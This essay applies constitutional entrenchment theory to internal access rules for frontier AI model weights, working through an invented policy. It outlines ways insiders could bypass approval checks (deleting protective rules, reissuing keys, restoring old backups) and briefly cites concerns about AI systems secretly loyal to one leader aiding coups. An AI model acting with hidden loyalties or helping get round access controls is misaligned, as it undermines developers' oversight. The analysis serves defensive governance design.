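# Constitutional entrenchment and amendment procedures as models for changing access rules at frontier AI developers

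## Who may change the rules on access to frontier AI

Companies that build the most capable AI systems have access policies, which are rules on who may use, copy, modify or inspect those systems, and on what conditions. Part of an access policy's purpose is to restrain the company's own staff. This means writing rules for people who can also rewrite them, a problem constitutional lawyers have worked on for more than two centuries. Constitutions deal with it through special amendment procedures. Some require two thirds of the votes, the consent of several bodies, or a long wait, and a few prohibit any amendment of certain clauses.

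Suppose a frontier AI developer requires two people to approve any copying of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work). If one executive can repeal this rule at will, it gives no protection against that executive and little against anyone who can pressure them. The rule's strength therefore depends on a second, usually less visible rule about who may change it.

### Models, weights and access

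Frontier AI has no exact boundary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) uses the term for particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time, so a model leaves the category as better ones arrive.

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. A system combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window and filters that block dangerous requests. Customers normally access the system, including its filters, while some employees can access the model directly.

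The weights are numbers that represent the strength of the connections inside the model, and training repeatedly adjusts them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who copies the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture (its basic layout, which the weights themselves may reveal) and enough computing power to run it, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or fragments of words. The developer cannot restrict, monitor or recall the copy. By 2024, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

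Most work with a model does not require reading its full weights. Staff can run the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy, so an access policy can allow broad use while tightly restricting copying.

A short policy will do for worked examples. This one is an invention and belongs to no real developer:

- Rule A: The access system logs all use of the strongest internal model.
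- Rule B: Two people must approve any access to the model's weights.
- Rule C: A list determines which staff groups have access to the model.
- Rule D: A committee of five, whose members the chief executive appoints, may change any rule by three votes.

On paper, three committee members can change this example policy and nobody else can. But rules A to C take effect through software settings that assign accounts to groups, hold each request for the weights until two approvals arrive, and log each session. An administrator, someone with the technical power to change what the access system enforces, may be able to add an account to a permitted group or switch off the second approval without any vote. If the same administrator can also pause the log, rule A will leave no record of the change.

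The written rule and the software setting that enforces it can be changed separately. If the committee repealed rule B, the system would still require two approvals until an administrator altered the setting. An administrator could also remove the check while rule B stayed in force, and the system would then allow access with a single approval even though each such access would breach the rule. A chief executive who wants the weights without a second approver therefore needs either three votes or one cooperative administrator, and a safeguard on the votes does not prevent an administrator from changing the setting.

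### Why insiders matter

Developers' staff usually get to use a new model well before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch, and that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally from 24 February 2026 before announcing it on 7 April. Even then, Anthropic released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Insiders may also work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters that developers normally apply to public models. An employee or contractor with privileged access could misuse such a model, secretly alter it or steal the weights, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government or a criminal group.

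In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took the worry about insiders much further. They argue that people who seize a state have so far needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but that advanced AI could do the helpers' work. They worry partly about AI systems loyal to one leader, openly or in secret. Their concern most relevant to access policy is what they call exclusive access, where a few senior people in an AI project or a government might have sole use of systems that surpass humans at developing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and attacking computer networks. Those people could use the systems to build up their power until they were able to stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

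They propose safeguards based on this diagnosis. Developers should adopt rules against using AI for coups and train their models to follow those rules. Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties. Several independent parties should share access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access. Security should prevent even senior executives from accessing models without guardrails. Governments should oversee frontier projects more closely and buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

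This forecast depends on AI becoming much better than people at the relevant tasks and on one group's lead lasting long enough to be useful. Delaney and colleagues present mixed evidence on the second condition. The period in which companies use new models only internally has become shorter since GPT-4, which leaves less time to exploit a lead. But they also expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because a release would help competitors, and that would widen the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has. Rule B also addresses a much more ordinary threat, an engineer who sells a copy of the weights, so one can support it without believing in the coup.

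In the coup argument, the insider is the chief executive rather than a rogue engineer. The chief executive would defend the policy against a rogue engineer, but the policy's only protection against the chief executive is the procedure for changing it. Under rule D, that protection consists of five people whom the chief executive picked.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to follow the plan they describe. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The content of the rules is therefore largely up to whoever inside the company has the power to change them.

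### Rules about rules

The standard terms for this come from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, whose *The Concept of Law* (1961) distinguishes primary from secondary rules. Primary rules impose duties to do something or refrain from it. Secondary rules confer powers to identify primary rules, change them or settle whether someone has broken them. In the example policy, rule B (do not open the weights without two approvals) is mainly a primary rule, and rule D is a secondary one.

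To show why a society needs both, Hart imagined a community with only primary rules and no legislature, courts or officials. A small, close-knit group in a stable environment could live like that, and a research team of ten people could probably work that way if they all understood that nobody copies the weights without asking. In a larger or faster-changing group, three defects appear, and Hart matched each with a type of secondary rule.

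The first defect is uncertainty. When people disagree about what the rules are, they have nowhere to look. The remedy is a rule of recognition, which picks out the features that mark something as a rule of the group. In its simplest form, it may refer to a list on a public monument. Writing the list down is an important step, but for Hart the crucial one is that people treat the list as the proper way to settle doubts. For example, staff at an AI developer might treat the text in the company's policy register as the access policy, rather than a manager's email or an old wiki page. How this acceptance works matters a great deal when someone tries to amend the amendment procedure itself.

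The rules are also static. They can grow or decay with habit, but nobody can change them deliberately. A rule of change, such as Rule D, makes this possible by specifying who may make or repeal rules and, often, by what procedure.

The last defect is inefficiency. Disputes about whether someone has broken a rule drag on because nobody has authority to settle them. Rules of adjudication give somebody that authority, but the example policy has no such rules. If an engineer opens the weights with one written approval and one unwritten approval, rules A to D don't determine who decides whether that was a breach. A developer could fill the gap by adding a rule that a security panel decides.

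These types overlap in practice. *Hart's Positivism* (2019), a set of Pomona College course notes, treats Article I, Section 7 of the US Constitution, on bills that Congress passes and the President signs, as both a rule of change and a rule of recognition. Rule D can also serve as both if staff accept a signed record of three votes as proof that a new rule is in force. Rules of adjudication overlap with rules of recognition too. Hart observed that when a court has the final word on whether someone broke a rule, its judgments also become authority on what the rule is. A security panel that repeatedly holds that a nod in a corridor counts as an approval has changed what rule B requires without a committee vote.

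Two further points in Hart help with the gap between the written rules and the software that enforces them. First, Hart held that a person can have a duty even when they know that nobody will ever find out about a breach. So if an administrator switches off the second approval, the duty to obtain it remains. Anyone who then takes the weights on one approval has broken rule B and can be held to account if the breach is discovered. Second, Hart likened legislation to private acts such as making a contract or a will, since all of them change what people owe one another. The two approvers under rule B hold a small power of this kind. Their consent lifts the prohibition for one request, whereas only the committee can lift it for everybody.

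In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, Peter Suber identifies the supreme rule of change as the one that can change every other rule, directly or indirectly, and that no other rule can change. In the example policy, that is rule D.

### What entrenchment is

Most institutions make all their decisions by the same procedures, which Barber (2016), in *Why entrench?*, calls their default rules. These rules set, for example, the quorum, how many times the body must consider a proposal and how many office-holders must approve it. An area of law is entrenched when changing it requires a special, more difficult process. Barber adds that an institution should have chosen its default rules for good reasons, so any departure from them needs an explanation.

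By this definition, nothing in the example policy is entrenched. A rule can be strict and still be easy to change. Rule B requires two people to approve each access, but three committee votes can abolish it. Three votes can also add a team to the list in rule C. A chief executive who cannot find two people willing to approve an access could instead look for three committee members willing to abolish rule B, and they would have to vote only once.

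Perry (2015), in *Entrenching and Undercutting*, summarises the three kinds of entrenchment that Barber distinguishes, and each would fit rule B:

- Entrenchment by form obliges the institution to express itself in a certain way. A repeal of rule B might count only if the text names the rule and sets out the arguments for keeping it, which would serve as a reminder.
- Entrenchment by time obliges it to deliberate for a certain period. A wait of thirty days would let a panic pass.
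- Entrenchment by expanded voting unit obliges it to find more agreement, inside or outside. The policy might require four votes out of five, or the consent of a body that the chief executive does not appoint.

Only the last of these gives anyone outside the committee a share in the decision. Three determined committee members can meet the other requirements themselves by writing the required text and waiting thirty days.

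Perry also describes the opposite departure, which he calls undercutting, where a special procedure makes change easier than the default. One of his examples is Britain's Parliament Act 1911, which allowed most legislation to pass without the agreement of the House of Lords. Undercutting can also be informal. In Canada, a bill needs the Governor General's assent to become law, but by convention the Governor General has no discretion to refuse. Similarly, if members of an access committee habitually approve whatever the chief executive sends them, the chief executive could in practice change the rules alone, even though the text of rule D still requires three votes.

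There seem to be two explanations, of the kind Barber asks for, for making rule B harder to change than the rest. First, the people it should restrain include the person who appoints the committee. Second, a mistake may be permanent. A parliament that repeals a good statute can usually pass it again the next year and restore much of its effect, but a developer that suspends rule B for an afternoon may lose control of the weights for good. Rule A has a weaker claim of the second kind, because nobody can reconstruct a log that the system never kept. Rule C has hardly any claim to extra protection. Teams form and dissolve, so a list that took four votes and a month to update would soon be wrong, which would tempt staff to work around it.

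Suppose the developer adds a sentence to the policy saying that the committee may change rule B only by four votes. Three members who want to repeal rule B are now one vote short. But rule D still lets three votes change any other rule, including the new sentence. The three members can delete that sentence and then repeal rule B on the same day, without breaking any rule. To stop them, the sentence would have to protect itself as well as rule B, and it would have to override rule D.

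## Can an amendment rule be used to amend itself?

The committee would pass such a sentence under rule D with three votes, and from then on three votes could no longer undo it. Legislatures and voters make changes like this fairly often. Yet the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued that no amendment rule can authorise its own replacement, because the attempt involves a contradiction. Most of his critics think he was wrong, but they disagree about why. They differ on what makes a new rule of change valid, and the answer also determines how much protection an entrenched rule offers against people who want to remove it.

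### Ross's paradox

Ross gave the fullest version of his argument in a 1969 article, which Suber, in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his book, simplifies. A constitution has an amendment clause under which an amendment is valid if, and only if, it meets condition K1. K1 might be ratification by three quarters of the states within seven years. Reformers want a new clause under which an amendment is valid if, and only if, it meets a different condition, K2. Each condition permits some amendments that the other forbids. Ross treats the change as a deduction:

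1. An amendment is valid if, and only if, it meets K1. (This is the existing clause.)
2. The new clause meets K1. (This is a fact, which an official certifies.)
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if, and only if, it meets K2.

Step 3 contradicts step 1, since each makes a different condition the only route to a valid amendment. A deduction is invalid if its premises are consistent with each other and its conclusion contradicts one of them. Ross believed that a legal change is valid only if the matching deduction is valid. On this view, an amendment clause cannot authorise its own replacement. If it is also the highest rule of change, no other rule can authorise the replacement either, so the clause can never be validly changed.

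In the example policy, K1 is three votes out of five. If the committee votes three to two to require four votes for future changes, the premise is that three votes are enough and the conclusion is that they are not.

Ross also objected that a rule which applies to itself must refer to itself, and that self-reference is meaningless. He compared such a rule to the sentence "This statement is false", where the search for what "this statement" refers to never ends. This objection has held up less well. Hart answered that a clause forbidding changes to a whole section, itself included, also refers to many other things, so it has a definite meaning. Ross then narrowed his claim to sentences that refer only to themselves. Ratti (2019), in *Three Kinds of Logical Indeterminacy in the Law*, reports that philosophers have almost entirely rejected the original claim, and deRosset (2025), in *Legal Grounds*,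 relies on an element of self-reference to explain how general laws can make particular acts illegal.

Since countries evidently do replace their amendment clauses, Ross needed another source for a new clause's authority, and he proposed an unwritten, unamendable rule above the constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the authority that the present clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. Suber finds this comically convenient, because the only reason to believe in the rule is that it would remove the contradiction. Norbert Hoerster imagined a nation that replaced its amendment clause in every generation for a hundred generations without referring to such a rule, and asked in what sense the rule governed it. Ross's rule also cannot explain the authority of the first clause, because it only passes authority from one clause to the next.

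### Replies that appeal to time

Most people's first reaction to the paradox is that the old and new clauses are never in force together, which was Hart's reply in "Self-Referring Laws" (1964). People use the original procedure until the new one replaces it, so the two do not conflict. Joseph Raz and Hoerster argued similarly. Eugenio Bulygin, whose version Ratti discusses, divides a constitution's history into "momentary constitutions". In the old clause, "constitution" then refers to the set of rules before the change, and in the new clause it refers to the set after it.

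Ross answered the reply from time, and Suber thinks his answer is correct as far as logic goes. Repealing the old clause ends the legal contradiction because only one clause is then in force, but the two statements remain inconsistent, and their dates make no difference to a deduction. Ross added that the new clause displaces the old one only because they conflict, under the usual principle that a later rule overrides an earlier one of the same rank, so the reply from time assumes the contradiction it is supposed to remove.

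John Finnis identified a further difficulty, which he called "transtemporal validation". If the old clause lapses the moment the new one begins, the new clause draws its authority from a rule no longer in force. Similarly, a deduction no longer proves its conclusion once a premise is withdrawn.

Suber concedes that a formal logic with built-in dates could probably remove the contradiction, though it would still rely on the rule that is no longer in force. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) attributes the contradiction to Ross's use of basic logic, which cannot represent time. Self-reference in an amendment clause in effect introduces a way to represent it. That seems the better explanation. Finnis's difficulty remains, but it troubles only those who already believe that law develops by deduction.

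Ratti finds a more practical gap in Bulygin's reply, which assumes that the new clause replaces the old one. This is true only if the legal system ranks later rules above earlier ones or if the new clause expressly repeals the old one. Otherwise both clauses remain in the constitution, and they do contradict each other. An access committee could easily make this mistake, though one sentence repealing the old rule would prevent it. If the committee adopts a rule that changes need four votes and forgets to delete the rule that they need three, staff will have two rules of change and no rule for choosing between them.

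### Acceptance instead of deduction

Hart also suggested briefly in the same essay that passing a law is not a deduction, so it is unclear why the rules of deduction should govern it. Suber considers this a complete answer and wishes Hart had relied on it. Suber develops it from the account of law in *The Concept of Law*, where the most basic rules are valid because people accept them.

Suber's evidence is mostly American. In 1990 he counted 47 states that had amended their amendment clauses, several more than once. No court had struck down any of these changes, and no losing party had argued that they were contradictory. He concludes that law can contain a real contradiction, because what counts as law depends on what people accept as law.

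Suber also argues that Ross's view would rule out every actual legal system. If every valid law had to follow from earlier valid laws, a legal system would need an infinite series of them, and none has one. Nor could a legislature make new law, since whatever follows from existing law is already law by implication. Some authority must therefore come from outside the series. Suber gives the analogy of a contract containing a clause that forbids its own revocation. The parties can agree to drop the clause, because their agreement gave the contract its force.

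In Hart's sense, officials accept a rule when they treat it as a shared standard, follow it in their work and criticise those who depart from it. This takes more than habit, but it doesn't require moral approval. Suber notes that Hart wavers on whether ordinary citizens must also accept the rules, though Hart mostly expects only acquiescence from them. Suber also worries about circularity, since acceptance may have authority only because people accept that it does. He thinks the circle is tolerable because the alternatives are an endless series of authorities or a final one with no justification.

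If acceptance can validate a contradictory change, it can also validate a change that broke the amendment procedure, which is more troubling for someone who wants to protect a rule. New Mexico's 1911 constitution, which Suber examines in detail, suggests how this can happen. Section 5 of its amendment article allowed changes to section 1, which set out the ordinary amendment procedure, only through a constitutional convention. In 1964 the state used the ordinary procedure to amend the article on the legislature, limiting what legislators could consider in even-numbered years to a list that did not include constitutional amendments. According to one attorney general, this had changed section 1 by implication, although no convention had met.

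His successor disagreed with his reasoning but also concluded that legislators could propose amendments only in odd-numbered years. In 1970 they proposed eight anyway. The successor doubted that a court would strike these down once the voters had ratified them. He also advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal section 5 itself. These advisory opinions come from a single state and some contradict each other, so they are weak evidence of what courts would do. But nobody stopped the 1964 change, even though the clause that should have prevented it was still in the constitution.

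Suber describes a stricter view, which he calls the procedural model, that lies between Ross's and Hart's. Under this model, a change is valid if people followed a valid procedure, even when the outcome contradicts the procedure's own basis. For example, a court may have jurisdiction only because the defendant supposedly lives in the state, then find that the defendant lives elsewhere, and its ruling still stands. Similarly, three certified votes can validly raise the threshold in rule D to four, but general approval cannot make a change valid if it got only two. Developers would benefit from training their staff in the procedural view, because it gives an administrator a reason to refuse an improper change that everyone else seems happy with.

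### Can anyone enact a change in what officials accept?

If the most basic rules rest on practice, an enactment may not be enough to change them. In *Constitutional Change and the Rule of Recognition*, Barczentewicz (2019) imagines a country where people drink tea at three o'clock and the legislature passes a statute moving tea to one o'clock. People may well comply, but the custom changes only when they do. An ultimate rule of recognition, meaning one that no further legal rule makes valid, is the same kind of practice. A legislature can influence it, but Barczentewicz concludes that no legal power can change it directly.

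Barczentewicz holds that rules of change, unlike ultimate rules of recognition, need not be customary, so a vote can directly alter a written amendment clause. But a vote cannot directly alter the practice of looking to that clause for the amendment procedure.

Other followers of Hart dispute the point. Neil MacCormick held that a legislature can have a legal power to change the rule of recognition, and Grant Lamond and Matthew Kramer appear to allow that officials may treat it as open to legal alteration. Barczentewicz partly agrees. Existing practice may oblige judges to accept whatever parliament enacts about the sources of law, in which case parliament has what he calls a "legal ability" to make the change, and the change is lawful. But judges must still act on it, and they may do so almost at once or refuse.

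### The two-step change

In the United States, an amendment normally needs the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, currently 38 of 50. Under an exception in Article V that is still in force, no state "shall be deprived of its equal Suffrage in the Senate" without its own consent (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2022). The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* explains that an amendment could still change the number of senators per state, as long as each state had the same number as the others.

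Suppose that 38 states want to give California more senators than Wyoming, and Wyoming refuses. A single amendment doing this would violate the exception in Article V, which expressly protects only the states' equal votes in the Senate and does not mention itself. The 38 states could therefore first pass an ordinary amendment deleting the exception, which by itself would not take votes away from any state. A second ordinary amendment could then reallocate the seats. *Article V*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, raises the same question.

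Most commentators reply that Article V's exception protecting the states' equal representation in the Senate also protects itself by implication, because it would otherwise be pointless. In 1855 Supreme Court Justice Wayne called it permanent and unalterable. Suber prefers a milder reading, in which deleting the exception would require the consent of every state that might lose from the deletion, which in effect means all of them. Douglas Linder, a legal scholar, thought that only a formalist would care whether equal representation was removed in one amendment or two, and that courts could justifiably decline to enforce limits meant to be permanent. Nobody has amended Article V, so no court has had to choose between these views. A company's access policy has no comparable body of commentary to supply an implied protection, so the company should write that protection into the policy.

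Suber calls a rule that protects itself "self-entrenched". Double entrenchment means protecting both a rule and the procedure that protects it. South Africa's constitution does this for its founding values, because the subsection of section 74 that sets the highest threshold for changing them applies the same threshold to itself. Germany's Article 79(3) places certain principles beyond amendment but does not mention itself.

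A self-entrenching clause can forbid any change to a rule and to the clause itself, or it can only raise the majority needed to change them. The first kind creates a puzzle, which Suber compares to a prison with two doors, where the prisoner must open the outer door before the inner one. There is no way out by deduction, but he expects courts to find one if enough people want the change, because he thinks law can tolerate paradox but not immutability. The second kind creates no such puzzle, since anyone who can assemble the larger majority can repeal the rule and its protection together.

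### Repairing the example policy

Suppose the developer now adds rule E, which requires five votes to change rule B, and leaves rule D at three. Three members who want to abolish the two-person check can still delete rule E first, because it covers only rule B, and then repeal rule B. Rule E gives each of the other two members a veto over changes to rule B, but they lose it when rule E is deleted.

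Protecting rule E against its own deletion closes this route but leaves others open:

| What needs five votes to change | What three members can still do |
|---|---|
| Rule B | Delete rule E, then repeal rule B |
| Rules B and E | Amend rule D so that three votes prevail over any other rule, then repeal rule B |
| Rules B, D and E | Leave rule B's text alone and add a rule letting executives open the weights on one approval in an "emergency" |
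| Rules B, D and E, and anything that weakens them | Nothing by vote, unless they can persuade whoever interprets the policy that a new rule does not weaken rule B |

The third row shows the method used in New Mexico, where an amendment to one article changed the effect of another. The last version therefore needs a reviewer with authority to decide whether an emergency rule weakens rule B.

Rule E also raises the question of whether three votes can adopt a rule that three votes cannot undo. Suber explains that Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited lawmaking power. A "self-embracing" power can be used to limit itself permanently, while a "continuing" power cannot, so each new holder has as much power as the last. Lawyers have long disputed which kind the British Parliament has. If the access committee's power is continuing, a later majority of three can ignore rule E. The developer can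 avoid a similar dispute by stating in rule D that the committee may bind its successors, or by having a body above the committee adopt rule E.

The repair lets any one member block a sensible correction to the amendment procedure, and if a seat falls vacant, nobody can change rule B or rule D until the chief executive fills it. Worse, rule D also lets the chief executive appoint the committee, so protecting the rule protects that power too. A chief executive who can replace the members over time can eventually collect five votes. The developer should settle who appoints the committee before it makes rule D hard to change.

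### When software enforces the rule

Even a perfectly drafted rule E governs only the constitution's text, which has effect because many officials act on it. A president who wants to rely on an invalid amendment needs clerks to publish it, judges to apply it and police to enforce it, and any of them may refuse. A bypass can therefore fail at this stage, which is the second step in Barczentewicz's account.

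An access system doesn't have to include such a step. Software carries out any command that arrives with sufficient credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and permissions that determine what a user can do. An administrator with sufficient credentials can switch off the second approval regardless of how the committee voted or whether it met at all. Other staff may rightly reject the change as invalid, but their rejection doesn't affect the setting.

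The administrator may also be following a rule other than the written one. Barczentewicz argues that acceptance has to be genuine, so the official account of a legal system can differ from the rules its officials actually follow. He mentions the Soviet Union's "telephone justice", in which judges decided cases as party officials instructed them by telephone. A developer is in a similar position if its administrators change settings whenever the chief executive sends a message. Its working rule of change would be that a request from the chief executive is enough, whether Rule D requires three votes or five.

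A written rule of change therefore binds the people at the top only if the developer divides the credentials in the same way as the votes. For rule E, each of the five members could hold a separate cryptographic key, and the system could be built to reject any change to the two-approval check that all five had not signed. Neither a three-to-two majority nor an administrator acting alone could then change the check.

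The two-step change is also possible in software. An administrator who cannot switch off the check may still be able to issue replacement keys, add an account to the list of signatories, install a different version of the program that counts signatures, or restore an old backup that predates the check. Each of these is equivalent to deleting rule E first. Double entrenchment in software means that every such operation needs the same five signatures as the check itself. The developer cannot extend this indefinitely, because somebody maintains the machines and can physically reach them. At that level the protection again depends on several people each being willing to refuse, though they may be a handful of engineers rather than the officials of a whole state.

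Software can also be stricter than any court. New Mexico's attorney general could suggest overlooking a defect in the procedure once the voters had approved the result. A system that requires five signatures will not act on four, however good the reason, and if one member loses a key, nobody can change the setting. Even if Suber is right that law cannot contain an immutable rule, a computer system can contain one by accident. The developer therefore needs a way to replace lost keys. If two administrators can do that on their own, they can issue themselves the missing signatures and change a setting that was meant to require five people.

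## Supermajorities and approval by separate bodies

In its repaired form, rule E lets any one of the five committee members block a change to rule B or to the amendment procedure. Constitutions usually require a supermajority (more than a simple majority) rather than unanimity, and many also require a second body to agree. A higher threshold means that anyone who wants a change has to persuade more people in the same group. If a second body must agree, they also have to persuade a different group, which matters a great deal if the chief executive picked everyone in the first one.

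### How a threshold protects the existing rule

In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, the political scientist George Tsebelis gives an example in which seven legislators hold positions 1 to 7 on a line, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own position. Amending the constitution takes five votes. If the current rule is at 3, legislators 4 to 7 want to move it right but have only four votes, and only legislators 1 and 2 want to move it left. The rule therefore stays at 3, and rules at 4 and 5 are stable for the same reason. A rule at 2 can be changed, because legislators 3 to 7 all prefer 3 and have the five votes needed. Only position 4 is stable if an amendment takes a simple majority of four, while every position from 2 to 6 is stable if it takes six votes.

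Suppose the positions are the number of approvals that each of seven committee members wants to require before anyone opens the weights. The policy currently requires two, and five members want three or more. Under a five-vote threshold, those five can raise the requirement to three. Under a six-vote threshold, it stays at two. A high threshold protects whatever rule is already in place, whether strict or lax, so a developer that entrenches rule B before settling on the right number will find any mistake hard to correct.

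The stable range depends on what the voters want as well as on the threshold. Tsebelis imagines a large shift of opinion in which legislators 1 and 2 keep their views and the other five move to the right. If amendments take five votes, only rules between legislator 3's old and new positions can change, and they can move only as far as the new one. If amendments take six votes, nothing can change, because legislator 2 has not moved. In each case, one member's vote completes the required majority, so a chief executive who already has the support of the members further along the line needs to persuade or replace only that member.

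Simple majority rule is less stable when a committee decides several issues together, such as how many approvals to require and how long to keep the logs. Tsebelis shows that no package is then generally stable, because some majority will always prefer a different one. Whoever chooses which packages come to a vote can exploit this. For example, a chief executive might win a research team's support for dropping the second approval by including the model access the team wants in the same proposal. In Tsebelis's example with seven legislators and two issues, requiring five votes restores a range of stable packages.

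A supermajority requirement doesn't constrain a faction that holds the whole supermajority. Before 1994, Mexico's governing party, the PRI, had enough seats to amend the constitution on its own, and Hungary's governing party won the two thirds it needed to do the same in 2010.

### When a second body adds protection

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as an individual or collective decision-maker whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Ordinary legislation in the United States has three (the House, the Senate and the President), unless two thirds of both houses override the President. Under rule D, the example policy has one, the committee. Its individual members are not veto players, because the votes of any three of the five are enough. If the same three always vote together, though, each becomes a veto player, because the group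 needs all three votes.

Adding a veto player never makes change easier, but it may make no difference. Suppose two veto players stand at positions 1 and 3 on a line and the developer adds another at position 2. Whenever the players at 1 and 3 both prefer a new rule to the present one, the player between them does too, so it never blocks a change they would have passed. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". A body that answers to the same leader as an existing veto player is absorbed too. If the chief executive appoints a security panel from the same circle as the access committee, the two formal veto players under rule B are in practice one.

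In France, certain government decrees, called ordinances, need the President's signature, which can act as a veto of this kind. When the President belongs to the parliamentary majority, the signature is a formality. But when President Mitterrand, a socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign. The majority then introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, over which he had no veto. So his veto mattered only while he disagreed with the majority, and only until the majority found another route. A security panel that must approve changes to rule B, but not "temporary exceptions" to it, could be bypassed in the same way.

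The idea that the second body must differ from the first is much older than veto player theory. *Federalist 62*, one of the essays written in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution, argues that a senate "doubles the security to the people" because usurpers would need the support of two distinct bodies instead of one. It adds that the two are less likely to conspire the more they differ, and recommends making them as different as they can be while still working together. "Doubles" is a figure of speech, since a second body can add anything from no security, if it is a copy of the first, to almost complete protection.

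Veto bodies that differ from the majority also attract opposition. Ganghof and Eppner (2016) studied upper houses and similar institutions in parliamentary and semi-presidential democracies, some of which, including Denmark, have abolished theirs. They found that reformers were more likely to weaken or abolish a restrictive veto body unless its membership consistently resembled that of the other chamber. A developer should likewise expect someone to question whether a panel that refuses the chief executive should exist, so the rule that creates the panel needs at least as much protection as rule B.

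### The example policy in numbers

How much each device adds depends on how likely the voters are to support a proposal. Suppose each of the five members independently backs a harmful change, such as abolishing rule B, with probability 0.3. There are 10 ways to choose three supporters out of five, so the chance of exactly three votes is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.23%. The chance of exactly four is 2.84% and of five 0.24%. The change therefore passes 16.3% of the time under rule D, which requires three votes, and would pass 3.1% of the time if it needed four.

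If each of a body's *n* members independently votes yes with probability *p*, and approval requires at least *k* yes votes, the probability of approval is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *pʲ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

Now suppose the chief executive controls three of the members. With a three-vote threshold, the change passes every time. A four-vote threshold requires one of the other two members to agree, which happens 51% of the time. If the developer instead keeps the three-vote threshold and also requires approval from a separate, independent body of three that decides by two votes, the change passes 21.6% of the time.

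Safeguards also stop some good changes. If each member backs a good change with probability 0.8, it passes 94% of the time when three votes are required but only 74% when four are. The table's comparison assumes that members of the separate body are as likely as independent committee members to back each kind of change.

| What a change needs | Harmful change passes, all members independent | Harmful change passes, chief executive controls three of the five | Harmful change passes, chief executive controls all five | Good change passes, all members independent |
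|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 votes | 16.3% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| 4 of 5 votes | 3.1% | 51% | 100% | 74% |
| 5 of 5 votes | 0.2% | 9% | 100% | 33% |
| 3 of 5 votes, and 2 of 3 in a separate body | 3.5% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 votes, and 2 of 3 in a separate body | 0.7% | 11% | 21.6% | 66% |

When all members are independent, adding a separate body stops harmful changes almost as well as requiring a fourth vote, and it lets through more good ones. Part of that advantage comes from having eight voters instead of five. If the same eight people sat on one committee and needed five votes, a harmful change would pass 5.8% of the time and a good one 94%. Separation itself matters when someone controls the first committee. With three loyal members on the merged committee, the chief executive would get a harmful change through 47% of the time, and with five, could pass it without any other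 votes. With two separate bodies, the chance is 21.6% in both cases.

These probabilities are invented, and they assume a single attempt. If members decided afresh each time, at least one of ten attempts to abolish rule B would succeed 83% of the time if three votes were required, and 27% of the time if four were. Real committee members are more consistent, but people get tired of refusing, and someone who wants to copy the weights needs to succeed only once. A developer could therefore bar anyone from reintroducing a defeated proposal for some months.

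### Why a fixed threshold grows stricter

Committees tend to grow as companies do, and a threshold of two thirds or four fifths is harder to reach in a larger body. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) illustrates this with voters who decide by tossing a coin. Under a two-thirds rule, a proposal passes 50% of the time with three voters, 34% with six, 19% with twelve, 8% with twenty-four and less than 1% with a hundred. Chance often produces a lopsided vote in a small group, but in a large group the result stays close to the average opinion, so a proposal on which opinion is evenly divided almost never gets two thirds.

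*Amending the Constitution* (Dixon and Holden 2009) presents a fuller model of what it calls "voting rule inflation". People choose a policy, represented by a number between 0 and 1, and a threshold for changing it later. They know how preferences are spread through the group but not what their own will be. Once they learn their own preferences, a coalition that meets the threshold can change the policy. A low threshold exposes each person to "oppression", in which a majority gains a little from a change that hurts that person badly, while a high one risks "blocking", in which a few people prevent a change that would benefit many. As the group grows, oppression becomes less likely and blocking more likely, so the best threshold falls.

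One of their worked examples has five voters, the same number as the committee in rule D. The voters' preferences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each voter's loss grows exponentially with the distance between the policy and their preference. A coefficient represents the issue's importance by setting how steeply the loss grows. A simple majority is best when the coefficient is below about 2.7, four votes are best between about 2.7 and 9, and unanimity is best above that. At a coefficient of 5, a group of five should require four votes, while a group of three should require all three. For the example policy, this supports a simple majority for the staff list in rule C and a stricter threshold for rule B.

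Dixon and Holden then applied the model to Article V of the US Constitution. The people who drafted it had recently lived under the Articles of Confederation, which the states could amend only unanimously. Between 1781 and 1783, the veto of a single state defeated several proposals to let Congress levy taxes. The drafters also considered letting two thirds of the states ratify an amendment, but thought that too easy and settled on three quarters. Dixon and Holden assume that the thresholds they chose were ideal for 1789, when there were 26 senators, 65 members of the House and 13 states. By 2008 there were 100, 435 and 50. To strike the same balance between blocking and oppression in 2008, the thresholds would have to be much lower:

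| Body | Threshold in Article V | Equivalent in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | 67% | 59% |
| House of Representatives | 67% | 53% |
| States | 75% | 62% |

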